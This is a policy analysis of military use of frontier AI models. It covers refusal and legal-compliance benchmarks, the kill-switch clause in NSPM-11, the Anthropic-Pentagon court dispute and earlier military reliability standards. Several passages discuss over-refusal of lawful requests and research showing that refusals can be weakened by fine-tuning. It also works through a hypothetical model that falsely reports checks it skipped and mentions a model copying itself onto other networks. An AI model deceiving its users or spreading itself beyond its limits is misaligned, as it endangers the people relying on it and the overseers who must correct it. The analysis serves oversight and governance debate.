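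**A separate version** would let the lab train a model to answer soldiers' questions without changing the public one. Albergotti describes the Gemini model on the Pentagon's AI platform as a specialised version, though it isn't clear whether that version refuses less. The lab would have to store the military version securely and keep its training examples out of public models. If somebody stole a copy that answered questions about bombs, the Pentagon couldn't revoke their access the way it could revoke a user's account.

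**A model trained for the task** could know a lot about bomb disposal and very little about, say, making chemical weapons. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), the company's earlier paper on its military model, lists following the laws of armed conflict among its goals. But a model small enough to run on a field computer may understand the law poorly. In the WARBENCH scenarios, the three small models recommended legally compliant actions 31% to 38.5% of the time, compared with 85% to 92% for the leading commercial models. Compressing a model to save memory lowered compliance further. Under heavy compression, the rate for one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 31.0% to 7.5%, a much larger proportional drop than in the quality of its tactical decisions.

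The Pentagon should probably start with verified accounts and new instructions, then measure how many lawful questions the model still refuses. It should pay for retraining only if that number is too high. Retraining might be necessary for a bomb-disposal unit, though perhaps never for a supply sergeant.

### Does refusing less make a model less safe?

Replacing staff officers with a model weakens a check on unlawful strikes if the model doesn't refuse unlawful requests. Suppose ten officers prepare a strike, and each independently has a 20% chance of objecting if the target is unlawful. The chance that at least one objects is 89%. If one officer does the work with a model that never refuses, the chance of an objection falls to 20%. If the model instead refuses 95% of unlawful requests, independently of the officer, the chance that either the officer or the model objects is 96%.

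Models can sometimes provide such a check. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave eight models 322 prompts designed to get them to violate international humanitarian law, for example by advising on how to target civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best refused more than 98%. The paper calls these refusals encouraging but fragile. The prompts were openly unlawful, and GAO's tests suggest a determined officer could find wording that avoided a refusal.

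Training against false refusals might also weaken the refusals the military wants to keep. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that training small open models to answer harmless questions they tended to refuse could also make them comply with harmful requests. Ordinary training for other purposes can also weaken refusals. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) suggests that this happens because refusal shares some of a model's internal components with other abilities, so changing one can change the other. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) notes that mixing safety examples into the training, now a common practice, helps preserve refusals. None of these results shows how much a frontier lab's own training would weaken a military version's refusals, but they are a good reason to test for it.

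Refusing a lawful question is a failure of reliability and can make the law harder to follow. If an officer asks how to treat a wounded prisoner and the model refuses to answer, he has to decide without its help. Johns and colleagues warn that refusals tend to concentrate in such high-stakes cases, including detainee handling.

Defenders of the Pentagon's position add that lawful authority rests with commanders, who, unlike a model, answer to courts and elected officials. In iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*, Michael objects to any company setting policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". He was discussing contracts, but the argument also applies to refusals that a company trains into its model. It is strongest for clearly lawful requests. A commander has no authority to give an unlawful order, so a model that refuses one isn't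 overriding a decision that Congress left to the commander.

Refusals are also an inconsistent check on illegality. In the WARBENCH tests, all three leading commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any that were set in the former Soviet states, though the violence was similar. Across the nine models tested, refusal rates and legal compliance had a correlation of about 0.7, so Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that the two are "completely decoupled". But most of that correlation comes from the small models, which refused least and broke the law most, probably because they understood the scenarios poorly. Among the three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6 refused least and complied with the law most.

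A model can also recommend something unlawful without being asked to, and refusing bad requests wouldn't prevent that. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three then-current models. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%.

Fewer refusals therefore mean less safety when the requests are unlawful, but mostly not when they are lawful. A requirement for "minimal refusal rates" doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose one request in 1,000 is unlawful. Two models each refuse 1% of lawful requests, but the first refuses 95% of unlawful ones and the second only 10%. Their overall refusal rates are 1.09% and 1.01%. A buyer who looked only at these totals would slightly prefer the second model, even though it complies with 90% of unlawful requests.

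Testers should instead use one set of lawful questions and another of unlawful orders, both approved by military lawyers, and report the results separately. They should rerun both sets after any retraining. If a new version answers more of the technician's questions but also agrees to more attacks on hospitals, the lab has to fix that version before the military uses it.

Many real orders won't fit neatly into either set. Whether a strike on a bridge near a hospital is lawful may depend on facts the model doesn't have. If the model refuses, it may stall a lawful operation, but if it complies, people may overlook the hospital. Johns and colleagues suggest using a separate program to check the model's output for possible legal violations and pass doubtful cases to a person. In this example, the model would draft the plan, and the checker would hold it until a lawyer had assessed the risk to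 the hospital.

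## Who may restrict or switch off a model the military depends on?

Under current US policy, the Department of Defense may restrict or switch off a model its forces depend on, but the company that built the model needs the government's approval to do so. President Trump set this rule in NSPM-11 in June 2026. By then the department had spent months fighting Anthropic over the related question of whether a company may forbid some lawful uses of its model. A federal appeals court sided with the department in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

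The rule protects troops from a supplier that changes its mind, but it also removes the fastest remedy a lab has when it discovers that a model already in use is dangerous.

### Safety controls as points of failure

Mission assurance requires a model to plan well, stay available and keep working the same way. An officer who uses a model to plan a brigade's fuel supply therefore wants to know who could interrupt access to it. That might be an enemy who cuts the network, a cloud company whose bill hasn't been paid, or a lab that objects to the war.

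A lab can limit the damage when something goes wrong if it can monitor how people use its model, block some requests, replace a faulty version or shut the model down. It could also use any of these safety controls to interrupt a mission, and an officer who depends on the model has only the lab's word that it won't.

Anthropic had already given up most of these powers in Claude Gov, the version it makes for national security agencies. Judge Rita Lin described the differences in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her August ruling in one of Anthropic's lawsuits:

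| Control | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Shapes what the model will do | Also shapes it, in a version tailored for government |
| Live monitoring | Detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
| Usage policy | Full set of restrictions | Fewer restrictions, which Anthropic can't enforce technically |
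| Changing or stopping a model in use | Possible where Anthropic hosts it | Impossible for Anthropic |

Anthropic can still influence future versions because it trains them. But the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, according to evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut.

### The supplier clause in NSPM-11

The White House told agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on. Nguyen and Horowitz summarise this as a ban on "kill switches".

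The wording leaves unclear what the government can approve. The phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" comes directly after "materially modify". On a strict reading, approval applies only to modifications, so a company could not have the ability to disable a system, even with approval. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), however, applies "prior approval" to disabling, degrading and modifying. This looser reading is more practical, since a lab and the department might want to agree in advance on when a model should stop.

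The clause covers what a company can do, regardless of its intentions. A lab that ran the Army's model on its own servers would have the forbidden ability even if it promised never to use it. If the lab instead hands over a copy that runs on computers it can't reach, as Anthropic does, it no longer has that ability.

The White House backed the clause with a termination rule. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, even where the company is only a subcontractor. They can terminate for default, meaning the company failed to perform and may have to cover the cost of a replacement, or for convenience, meaning the government is leaving for its own reasons and usually pays for work already done. A single emergency withdrawal presumably isn't a repeated pattern, but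 the White House didn't specify how many withdrawals would count as one.

Agencies can also grant waivers of up to a year if they need the company for national security. Permitted reasons include urgent operations, testing, and sharing intelligence about threats. The agency's head must report each waiver to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. An agency that depends heavily on a supplier can therefore keep using it while looking for another.

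The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), says the rule orders agencies to drop AI companies "that wish to limit how the government uses their products". This goes further than the text, which doesn't mention usage policies. A company that only forbids a use in its contract has no technical means of preventing it. But an official could argue that a company "prevents use" when it threatens to sue or end the contract. The clause therefore gives the department leverage in negotiations, even if a court would read it more narrowly.

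### How a contract dispute became a ban

The department had accepted limits from Anthropic before. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the department later gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms for the department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026, the terms allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence.

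The conflict started in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services.

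Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two limits in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael. He argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He objected to mass surveillance partly because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and partly because AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote the existing rules.

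Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because a designation would treat Claude as a danger to national security even though compelling its supply would imply that it was essential.

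Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company, including business unrelated to the military.

The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and excluded Anthropic from national security systems. On 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here". On 5 March, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran.

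### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws with different definitions of a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest term for the harm | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
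| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin, the California judge, had already temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, finding in the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* that they were probably unlawful and were doing Anthropic irreparable harm. By August the government had largely retreated from its main technical claim, that Anthropic had a secret way into models already in use. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

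The department's remaining claim was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, and it based this largely on the company's criticism in the press. Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She added that the department was free to buy its AI from somebody else.

The Washington court was more sympathetic to the department from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation, as reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war.

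In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with copies already in use. But according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could, in theory, send updates.

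They also cited times when Claude had refused government requests. In the California case, the government raised a 2025 incident in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that, under this reasoning, the government could designate a software company because it can cut off customers who don't pay or send them updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented for a similar reason, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deliberate subversion or deception, as the terms around it do.

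Because the two laws differ, both courts could be right about what counts as a risk. Katsas and his colleague accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive, and held that § 4713 doesn't require one. But the courts directly disagree about retaliation. Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic, while the Washington majority found that they were reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The majority noted that the department had kept negotiating even after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI.

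Anthropic petitioned on 13 October for a rehearing, including by the full court. The company argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a Trump-aligned think tank has urged the court not to, citing Anthropic's statements about the dangers of frontier AI. The case was still open in November, and no decision on the petition was known by early December.

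The ban on using Claude in work for the department stands until the court decides, but the September ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he also said the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities".

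### What did the other suppliers accept?

xAI reportedly agreed to "all lawful use" of Grok on classified systems in February, days before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Hegseth's strategy required an "any lawful use" provision in every AI contract, so OpenAI's should contain one.

OpenAI's deal apparently included some safeguards too. OpenAI and the department reportedly agreed to a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, according to Lin's order. He was writing about a competitor on the day he lost the department's business, so his verdict is weak evidence. How much a safety layer restricts the military depends on who controls it. If OpenAI could adjust a filter around the model during an operation, it would have more power to interrupt a mission than Anthropic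 had under Claude Gov's terms. If the department controls the filter, it can remove any safeguard it dislikes.

The agreements of May 2026 raised the number of suppliers for the department's classified networks from one to seven or eight, depending on the count. The expansion makes it harder for any one company to stop a mission by leaving. It also leaves a company with less leverage to negotiate limits, because the department can give the work to a competitor that didn't ask for any.

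### The department's best case

Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and commanders can lose their careers or go to prison for ignoring them. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, doesn't answer to voters. If Americans want stricter limits on military AI, they can elect people who will write them. A company that puts its own limits into a contract makes policy for the whole country, and a company with worse judgment than Anthropic could do the same.

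In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he argues on practical grounds that a company creates "operational uncertainty" if it supplies a model for critical missions while reserving control over lawful uses. If eight suppliers each had their own list of prohibited uses, an officer would need to check which model could be used for which task, and the lists might change during a war.

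Michael described a more direct problem in a court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility. Amodei says the limits concern "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, and Lin found no evidence that the company wanted any other role in operations. But a commander who has ten minutes before a missile hits her base can't spend five of them on the phone with a supplier. A firm rule she can read beforehand would be safer than an exception she has to request.

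The government also fears that a company might secretly act on its objections. At a hearing, the government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, said it worried that Anthropic would "manipulate the software" instead of just complaining, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Testers might miss such a change, since even labs struggle to find hidden behavior in their own models.

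This last fear applies to every lab, because OpenAI, Google and xAI also train the models they supply. The arguments about authority and uncertainty mainly justify buying from someone else, and don't explain why a contractor should lose access to Claude for work unrelated to weapons.

Michael answered on CNBC that the department's supply chain consists of weapons developers, and that Anthropic won't let them use Claude for weapons development or battlefield management. Those restrictions go beyond the two limits in the court record. Even if his description is accurate, a missile manufacturer could use another model for its missiles and keep Claude for its accounting. The lawyers at National Law Review think it unclear whether the current ban covers such an accounting tool, and they expect some contractors to drop Anthropic entirely to be safe.

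### Anthropic's best case

A model's developer knows much more than its customers about how the model fails. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Aircraft makers publish a maximum takeoff weight for similar reasons, and air forces don't treat it as a veto. But an air force can choose to exceed that limit in an emergency, so the comparison is a stronger argument for warning customers about a danger than for forbidding the use.

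The two sides may disagree less about autonomous weapons than it seems. The department's directive on these weapons already requires realistic tests and senior approval for most weapons that choose their own targets. If Claude is as unreliable as Amodei believes, careful reviewers would reject it for such a weapon, and the military would lose nothing from his limit. The limit matters if reviewers are careless or officials waive the review. Because this argument depends on reliability, the contract could make the limit expire once the model passes tests that both sides agreed on, including some run by people who work for neither side.

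Tests can't settle the dispute about surveillance. Suppose an agency may lawfully buy location records for a million Americans, and an analyst needs an hour to work out one person's habits from them. Covering everybody would take 500 analysts a year, so the agency looks only at people it has a reason to suspect. If a model needs ten seconds per person, 1,000 copies could cover everybody in under three hours. The law hasn't changed, but most people have lost the protection they got from the amount of labor required. A promise to use the model only lawfully doesn't restore it. Congress should decide what replaces that protection, and Anthropic's limit can at best be a temporary substitute until it does.

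Former service secretaries and retired senior officers have filed briefs supporting Anthropic, as have employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity, according to the docket at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Lin noted that while officials were defending the designation, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on the company's new Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. She thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

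Both sides may exaggerate what the two limits could do. Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude Gov and can't block a request, so limits like these give the company little power over operations and Americans little protection if officials decide to ignore them.

### Withdrawing a model that deceives its users

The supplier clause matters more when a lab discovers a fault. Suppose researchers find that in 3 of 200 test runs, the lab's current model claims to have checked a bridge's weight limit when it hasn't, and its reasoning explicitly mentions skipping the check. A delivery company uses this model commercially, and fifty Army brigades use a copy on a classified network to plan fuel convoys. The lab wants to withdraw the model from all of them.

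Under an ordinary commercial contract, the lab can act that afternoon. It runs the delivery company's model on its own servers, and such contracts commonly let a supplier suspend or replace a service for safety reasons. The lab's engineers can move customers to the previous version, search the logs for false claims, and warn anyone who relied on one. The delivery company may want a refund, but it can't insist on keeping the faulty model.

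The lab can't see the brigades' prompts, so it doesn't know whether a convoy has already relied on a false check, and it can't change or stop the copy they use. The supplier clause doesn't forbid the lab to warn the department, but it doesn't require a warning either. Once the department knows, it has to choose whether to keep the model, have a person check every bridge, return to an older version or switch to another company's model. The clause sets no deadline for this choice and names no official to make it. If the department wants a corrected version, the lab has to train one, and military testers have to approve it.

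Delay in replacing the model could do a lot of damage. If each of the fifty brigades makes six plans a day and 1.5% of plans contain a false check, the brigades together receive 4.5 such plans a day. They would receive about 810 if the department took 180 days to replace the model, which is the time it allowed for removing Claude, and about 14 if it took three days.

But letting the lab switch the model off could be worse. Suppose a brigade misses seven deliveries a month with the faulty model, twelve if its staff plan by hand, and four with the previous version. If the previous version isn't available, the commander is better off keeping a model she knows deceives her, and a sudden shutdown would leave some of her soldiers without fuel. If the previous version is ready, she should switch to it at once, which is also what the lab wants. In this case, most of the conflict between the lab and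 the military comes from the lack of a replacement.

### An agreement made in advance

A contract could give the brigades and the lab most of what they need without giving the lab a kill switch:

- **Notice:** The lab tells a named official with the right clearance within 24 hours of finding evidence of serious deception. It includes the test cases, so that military testers can reproduce the fault.
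- **Approval in advance:** The contract lists the faults that require action. If testers confirm one, the department restricts or replaces the model within three days, unless a senior commander signs an exception with reasons and an end date. Only the department can operate the switch.
- **Fallback:** The previous version and another company's model stay installed, authorized and tested for the same job. Staff also practice planning by hand.
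- **Protection for warnings:** The department agrees that an honest warning, or a request to withdraw a model, will never count toward the "pattern of conduct" that leads to termination.

This would satisfy even the strict reading of the supplier clause, because the lab could never disable anything itself. Congress may require the notice. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

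The protection for warnings may matter most. After what happened to Anthropic, a lab might worry that officials would treat a warning about a fault in its own model as another attempt to control them. It could then be tempted to fix the fault quietly in the next version and leave the brigades using the faulty one for months.

Keeping both the previous version and a second company's model as fallbacks costs money, since testers have to keep three models approved instead of one. The previous version may also share the fault, because labs often train successive versions in similar ways. Researchers should test it for the same deception before anyone switches to it. If it fails, the military can use the second company's model. Commanders also need delivery figures from a source other than the faulty model.

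A commander could still sign one exception after another. If only her own soldiers are at risk, she has good reason to judge carefully and the authority to decide. The argument for leaving the decision to her is much weaker if the fault could harm people outside the mission. For example, the lab might find that the model tries to copy itself onto other networks. The unit using the model would get all the benefit of keeping it, while hospitals or allied forces on those networks would bear much of the risk. For faults like this, the contract should give the decision to an official outside the unit's chain of command. Cleared experts should advise the official on the lab's evidence, and the decision should be due within hours.

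## Would military requirements change the labs' practice as a whole?

Military requirements would probably change the labs' practice only in part. The Department of Defense is too small a customer to make the leading labs test their public models differently, because each of its 2025 awards is worth at most about 0.2% of a year's revenue at OpenAI. It can still influence public models through engineers who work for both military and other customers, security rules, and the government's power to frighten a lab's other customers. That power is considerable, but there is more public evidence of officials using it to demand fewer restrictions than to demand better tests.

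Military requirements have changed civilian industries before. In the 1960s a missile program pushed chip makers to build parts that could run for years without failing. In the 1980s a military standard for secure computers helped make logins and audit logs ordinary features, although hardly anyone bought the most secure machines it described.

### How big a customer is the Pentagon?

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office capped each of its four awards at $200 million (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than $40 billion in August 2026, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*, so the cap on one award equaled about 0.5% of OpenAI's annualized revenue.

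The current share is smaller. Biddle reports that OpenAI's contract runs for two years, so its ceiling averages $100 million a year. That is at most 0.2% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, which had reached roughly $50 billion by September, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. The article attributes earlier reports of $70 billion to a miscalculation by investors. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports from the company's filing that Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, it takes in $200 million, the full two-year ceiling, about every 26 hours.

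These figures leave out later deals. OpenAI has not disclosed what it earns from its February 2026 agreement for classified networks. The Tech Portal's *OpenAI secures US Defense Department contract after Anthropic exit over AI restrictions* (2026) cites estimates that such contracts range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Even at $500 million a year, the agreement would be only 1% of OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic says all its government contracts together make up less than 1% of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. xAI may be easier to influence, because its parent company, SpaceX, told investors that good relations with US agencies are critical to its business.

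A small customer can get extra tests if they are cheap. By the earlier estimate, ten full-time graders could score a year of trials for the Army's supply-planning model, and $100 million a year would easily pay for that. Delaying a launch costs much more. If a new model would raise OpenAI's revenue by 5%, delaying its public release by a month would cost the company about $210 million, more than the entire award. A lab would therefore be willing to run military tests alongside its public launch, but it would have little financial reason to delay the launch for them.

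### Why the government's leverage exceeds its spending

The government can hurt a lab far more by damaging its other business than by canceling a contract. Anthropic says in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it may suffer "material revenue losses" because of the federal ban on Claude and the company's designation as a supply chain risk. It also warns that customers may delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections, and that its reputation could suffer however the court cases end (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

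Suppose a lab thinks that refusing a demand has a 20% chance of leading to a government ban, and that a ban would cost it 10% of its commercial revenue. Its expected loss is 2% of revenue, or ten times what the 2025 award is worth to OpenAI each year. A cautious executive might give in even if she didn't care about the contract.

The actual damage to Anthropic is harder to see. Its revenue rose 47% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, during the dispute, though it might have risen faster otherwise. Companies also list many risks in a prospectus because investors can sue if one is left out. Anthropic's list takes up about 94 of roughly 300 pages.

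The government action with the clearest effect on a public model came from a civilian department. In June the Department of Commerce imposed worldwide export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure compliance. The department later lifted the restrictions. No known military test requirement has changed a public product so quickly.

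The effect on safety depends on what officials use this leverage to demand. In February they demanded permission for all lawful uses. Warren (2026), a July letter to Hegseth, cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements with other companies would push Anthropic to drop its objections. The letter also points out that the department's only evidence of success when it announced those agreements was the amount of use: 1.3 million staff, tens of millions of prompts and hundreds of thousands of agents. A lab would conclude from this that the department wants few restrictions and a widely used product. Warren asked Hegseth how the department compares the accuracy of different companies' models for a given job, and there is no known public answer.

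Officials could use the same leverage to demand rigor. If they refused to buy any model whose developer hid failures from its testers, a lab might fear the bad publicity more than the lost sale. It would then have reason to improve its records for every model it makes.

### What could pass through engineers and security rules?

The labs and the department work together more closely than an ordinary software purchase requires. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted. All four 2025 agreements provide for sharing information in both directions. The labs may receive test data for military uses and threat briefings to inform the "development / release of technologies". The department hoped the exchange would lead to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models". In February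 2026 OpenAI also agreed to embed engineers with the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations.

A lab engineer who watches Army supply sergeants use a model might notice that the model skips the last row of a fuel table whenever two cells are merged. She could write a test for this error using invented tables and add it to the checks the lab runs on every new model. Civilian customers, such as delivery companies, would then get a better model too.

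She probably couldn't use the Army's tables to train that model. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department wants contracts for AI coding tools to guarantee that suppliers won't use government data or prompts to train public models. Lessons can therefore spread more easily than data, but only if someone with access to both projects rewrites a classified problem as an unclassified one.

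Dangerous skills could spread in the same way. The contracts list cybersecurity and autonomous systems among the areas for refinement. If engineers improve a model's ability to find weaknesses in an enemy's networks, and the lab uses the same training methods in its public model, the lab will need stronger safeguards for all users.

The labs also influence the department. Under the contracts, they brief it on "risk forecasting", predicting the dangers of their own upcoming models. Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that the labs' forecasts so far have offered little evidence. The department needs the labs' knowledge, since nobody else has studied their unreleased models. But if officials take their list of dangers from the companies they are supposed to check, the tests they write may add little to what the labs already do.

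Security work is more likely to carry over to a lab's public models. A military version of a model shares most of its training with the public version, so anyone who steals the public model's weights gets much of what the military paid for. This gives a lab that must protect the military version a reason to protect the public one too. The lab could still reserve its best security for the classified copy, and the public documents don't show what the labs have done.

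Harper's article also describes rules that took effect on 8 September for software the department builds with AI. Developers must treat code written by AI as "unverified input", have a person approve any change that affects safety or security, and record which models and versions they used. A contractor that writes logistics software for both the Army and a supermarket chain might find it simpler to keep such records for both. But the rules don't govern how a lab builds its own models. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, and no military rule requires a person to approve them.

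### Four earlier military standards

Armed forces have imposed demanding standards on suppliers many times, and the results outside the military have varied widely.

| Standard | Requirement | Who enforced it | What changed | Did civilian practice follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman parts, from about 1960 | Electronics that run for years without failing | The main contractor's staff, inside suppliers' plants | Far tighter control of manufacturing | Partly: methods spread, but the best parts stayed separate |
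| SUBSAFE, from 1963 | Proof that a submarine can keep water out and resurface | Independent Navy engineers and auditors | The Navy lost no certified submarine | Slowly: NASA studied it 39 years later |
| Orange Book, from 1983 | Graded security features and evidence for computers | Government evaluators, though buyers could ignore them | Logins, permissions and audit logs became common | Yes at the lower grades, hardly at the top |
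| Capability Maturity Model, from 1991 | Documented, repeatable ways of writing software | Assessors, and officials choosing contractors | Contractors formalized their work | Yes, widely, especially among outsourcing companies |

Minuteman missiles sat in underground silos, ready to launch at the first sign of an attack. Their gyroscopes took hours to warm up, so many of the electronics had to run continuously, perhaps for years. If a guidance system has 5,000 parts and each fails on average once in a million hours, one of them will fail about every 200 hours, or eight days. Parts 100 times as reliable would extend that to more than two years.

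Autonetics, which was responsible for the guidance system, sought an improvement of about that size, according to Electronic Design's *Firms Seek Ultrareliability For Minuteman Missile Program* (2000), which revisits the magazine's 1960 report. Autonetics planned to station specialists in each supplier's plant to watch how workers made the parts. It also gave every component a serial number and kept its manufacturing history, so engineers could trace a failed part to how the supplier had made it.

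Suppliers had good reason to cooperate, because by 1965 Minuteman was the largest single consumer of integrated circuits, according to the Computer History Museum. Temple (2013), in *Implosion*, a history of high-reliability electronics, explains that the program's methods led directly to parts for spacecraft and influenced the wider semiconductor industry. But ordinary chips didn't automatically get the same care. *Strict control kept out semiconductor flaws*, an article about the Apollo 11 moon landing, lists "separate high-reliability facilities" among the steps that chip makers had found important. A company with a separate production line can satisfy a demanding customer without changing its other products, and a lab could do the same with a separate military model.

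The military gave up some of what it had gained when it eliminated some of its standards in the 1990s. About a decade later, important satellites began to fail. Reviewers pointed to the missing standards, but Temple also blames purchasing reforms made by people who didn't understand how the changes would affect those choosing and checking parts.

The Navy created **SUBSAFE** after the submarine USS Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. It never established the exact cause, but it believes that a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. During the submarine's last stay in a shipyard, inspectors had used ultrasound to test as many of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints as they could without delaying the ship, which came to 145. The ship went to sea even though 14% of the tested joints were substandard, as Sullivan (2003) told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E.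 Sullivan*. That rate suggests more than 400 weak joints in the whole submarine.

The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months later. It requires written proof that workers used the right material, followed the design and tested the result, and the workers must sign for what they did. The Navy won't certify a submarine without that evidence, however good its builders are. One office sets the technical requirements, another manages cost and schedule, and a third audits the work, so a manager who is running late can't quietly relax a requirement.

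Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about thirteen in the next forty years. It lost one, USS Scorpion, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Submarines were also improving for other reasons, but even at half the old rate the Navy would have lost about seven. According to a later Department of War account, there had still been no loss of a certified submarine when it was written.

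Even so, the program weakened in the 1980s. A review found that people had grown complacent because of past success and had begun to treat firm requirements as goals. One lesson was that safety staff need enough authority and freedom from outside pressure.

Sullivan also called mission assurance "simply a side benefit" of SUBSAFE, which exists only to keep water out of the submarine and bring it back up. The Navy wrote a narrow safety requirement and got more dependable submarines as a result. This complicates the case for mission assurance, because a customer that starts by demanding a dependable model may not get a safe one.

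Civilian organizations were slow to learn from SUBSAFE. NASA formed a team to study it in August 2002, according to the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003).

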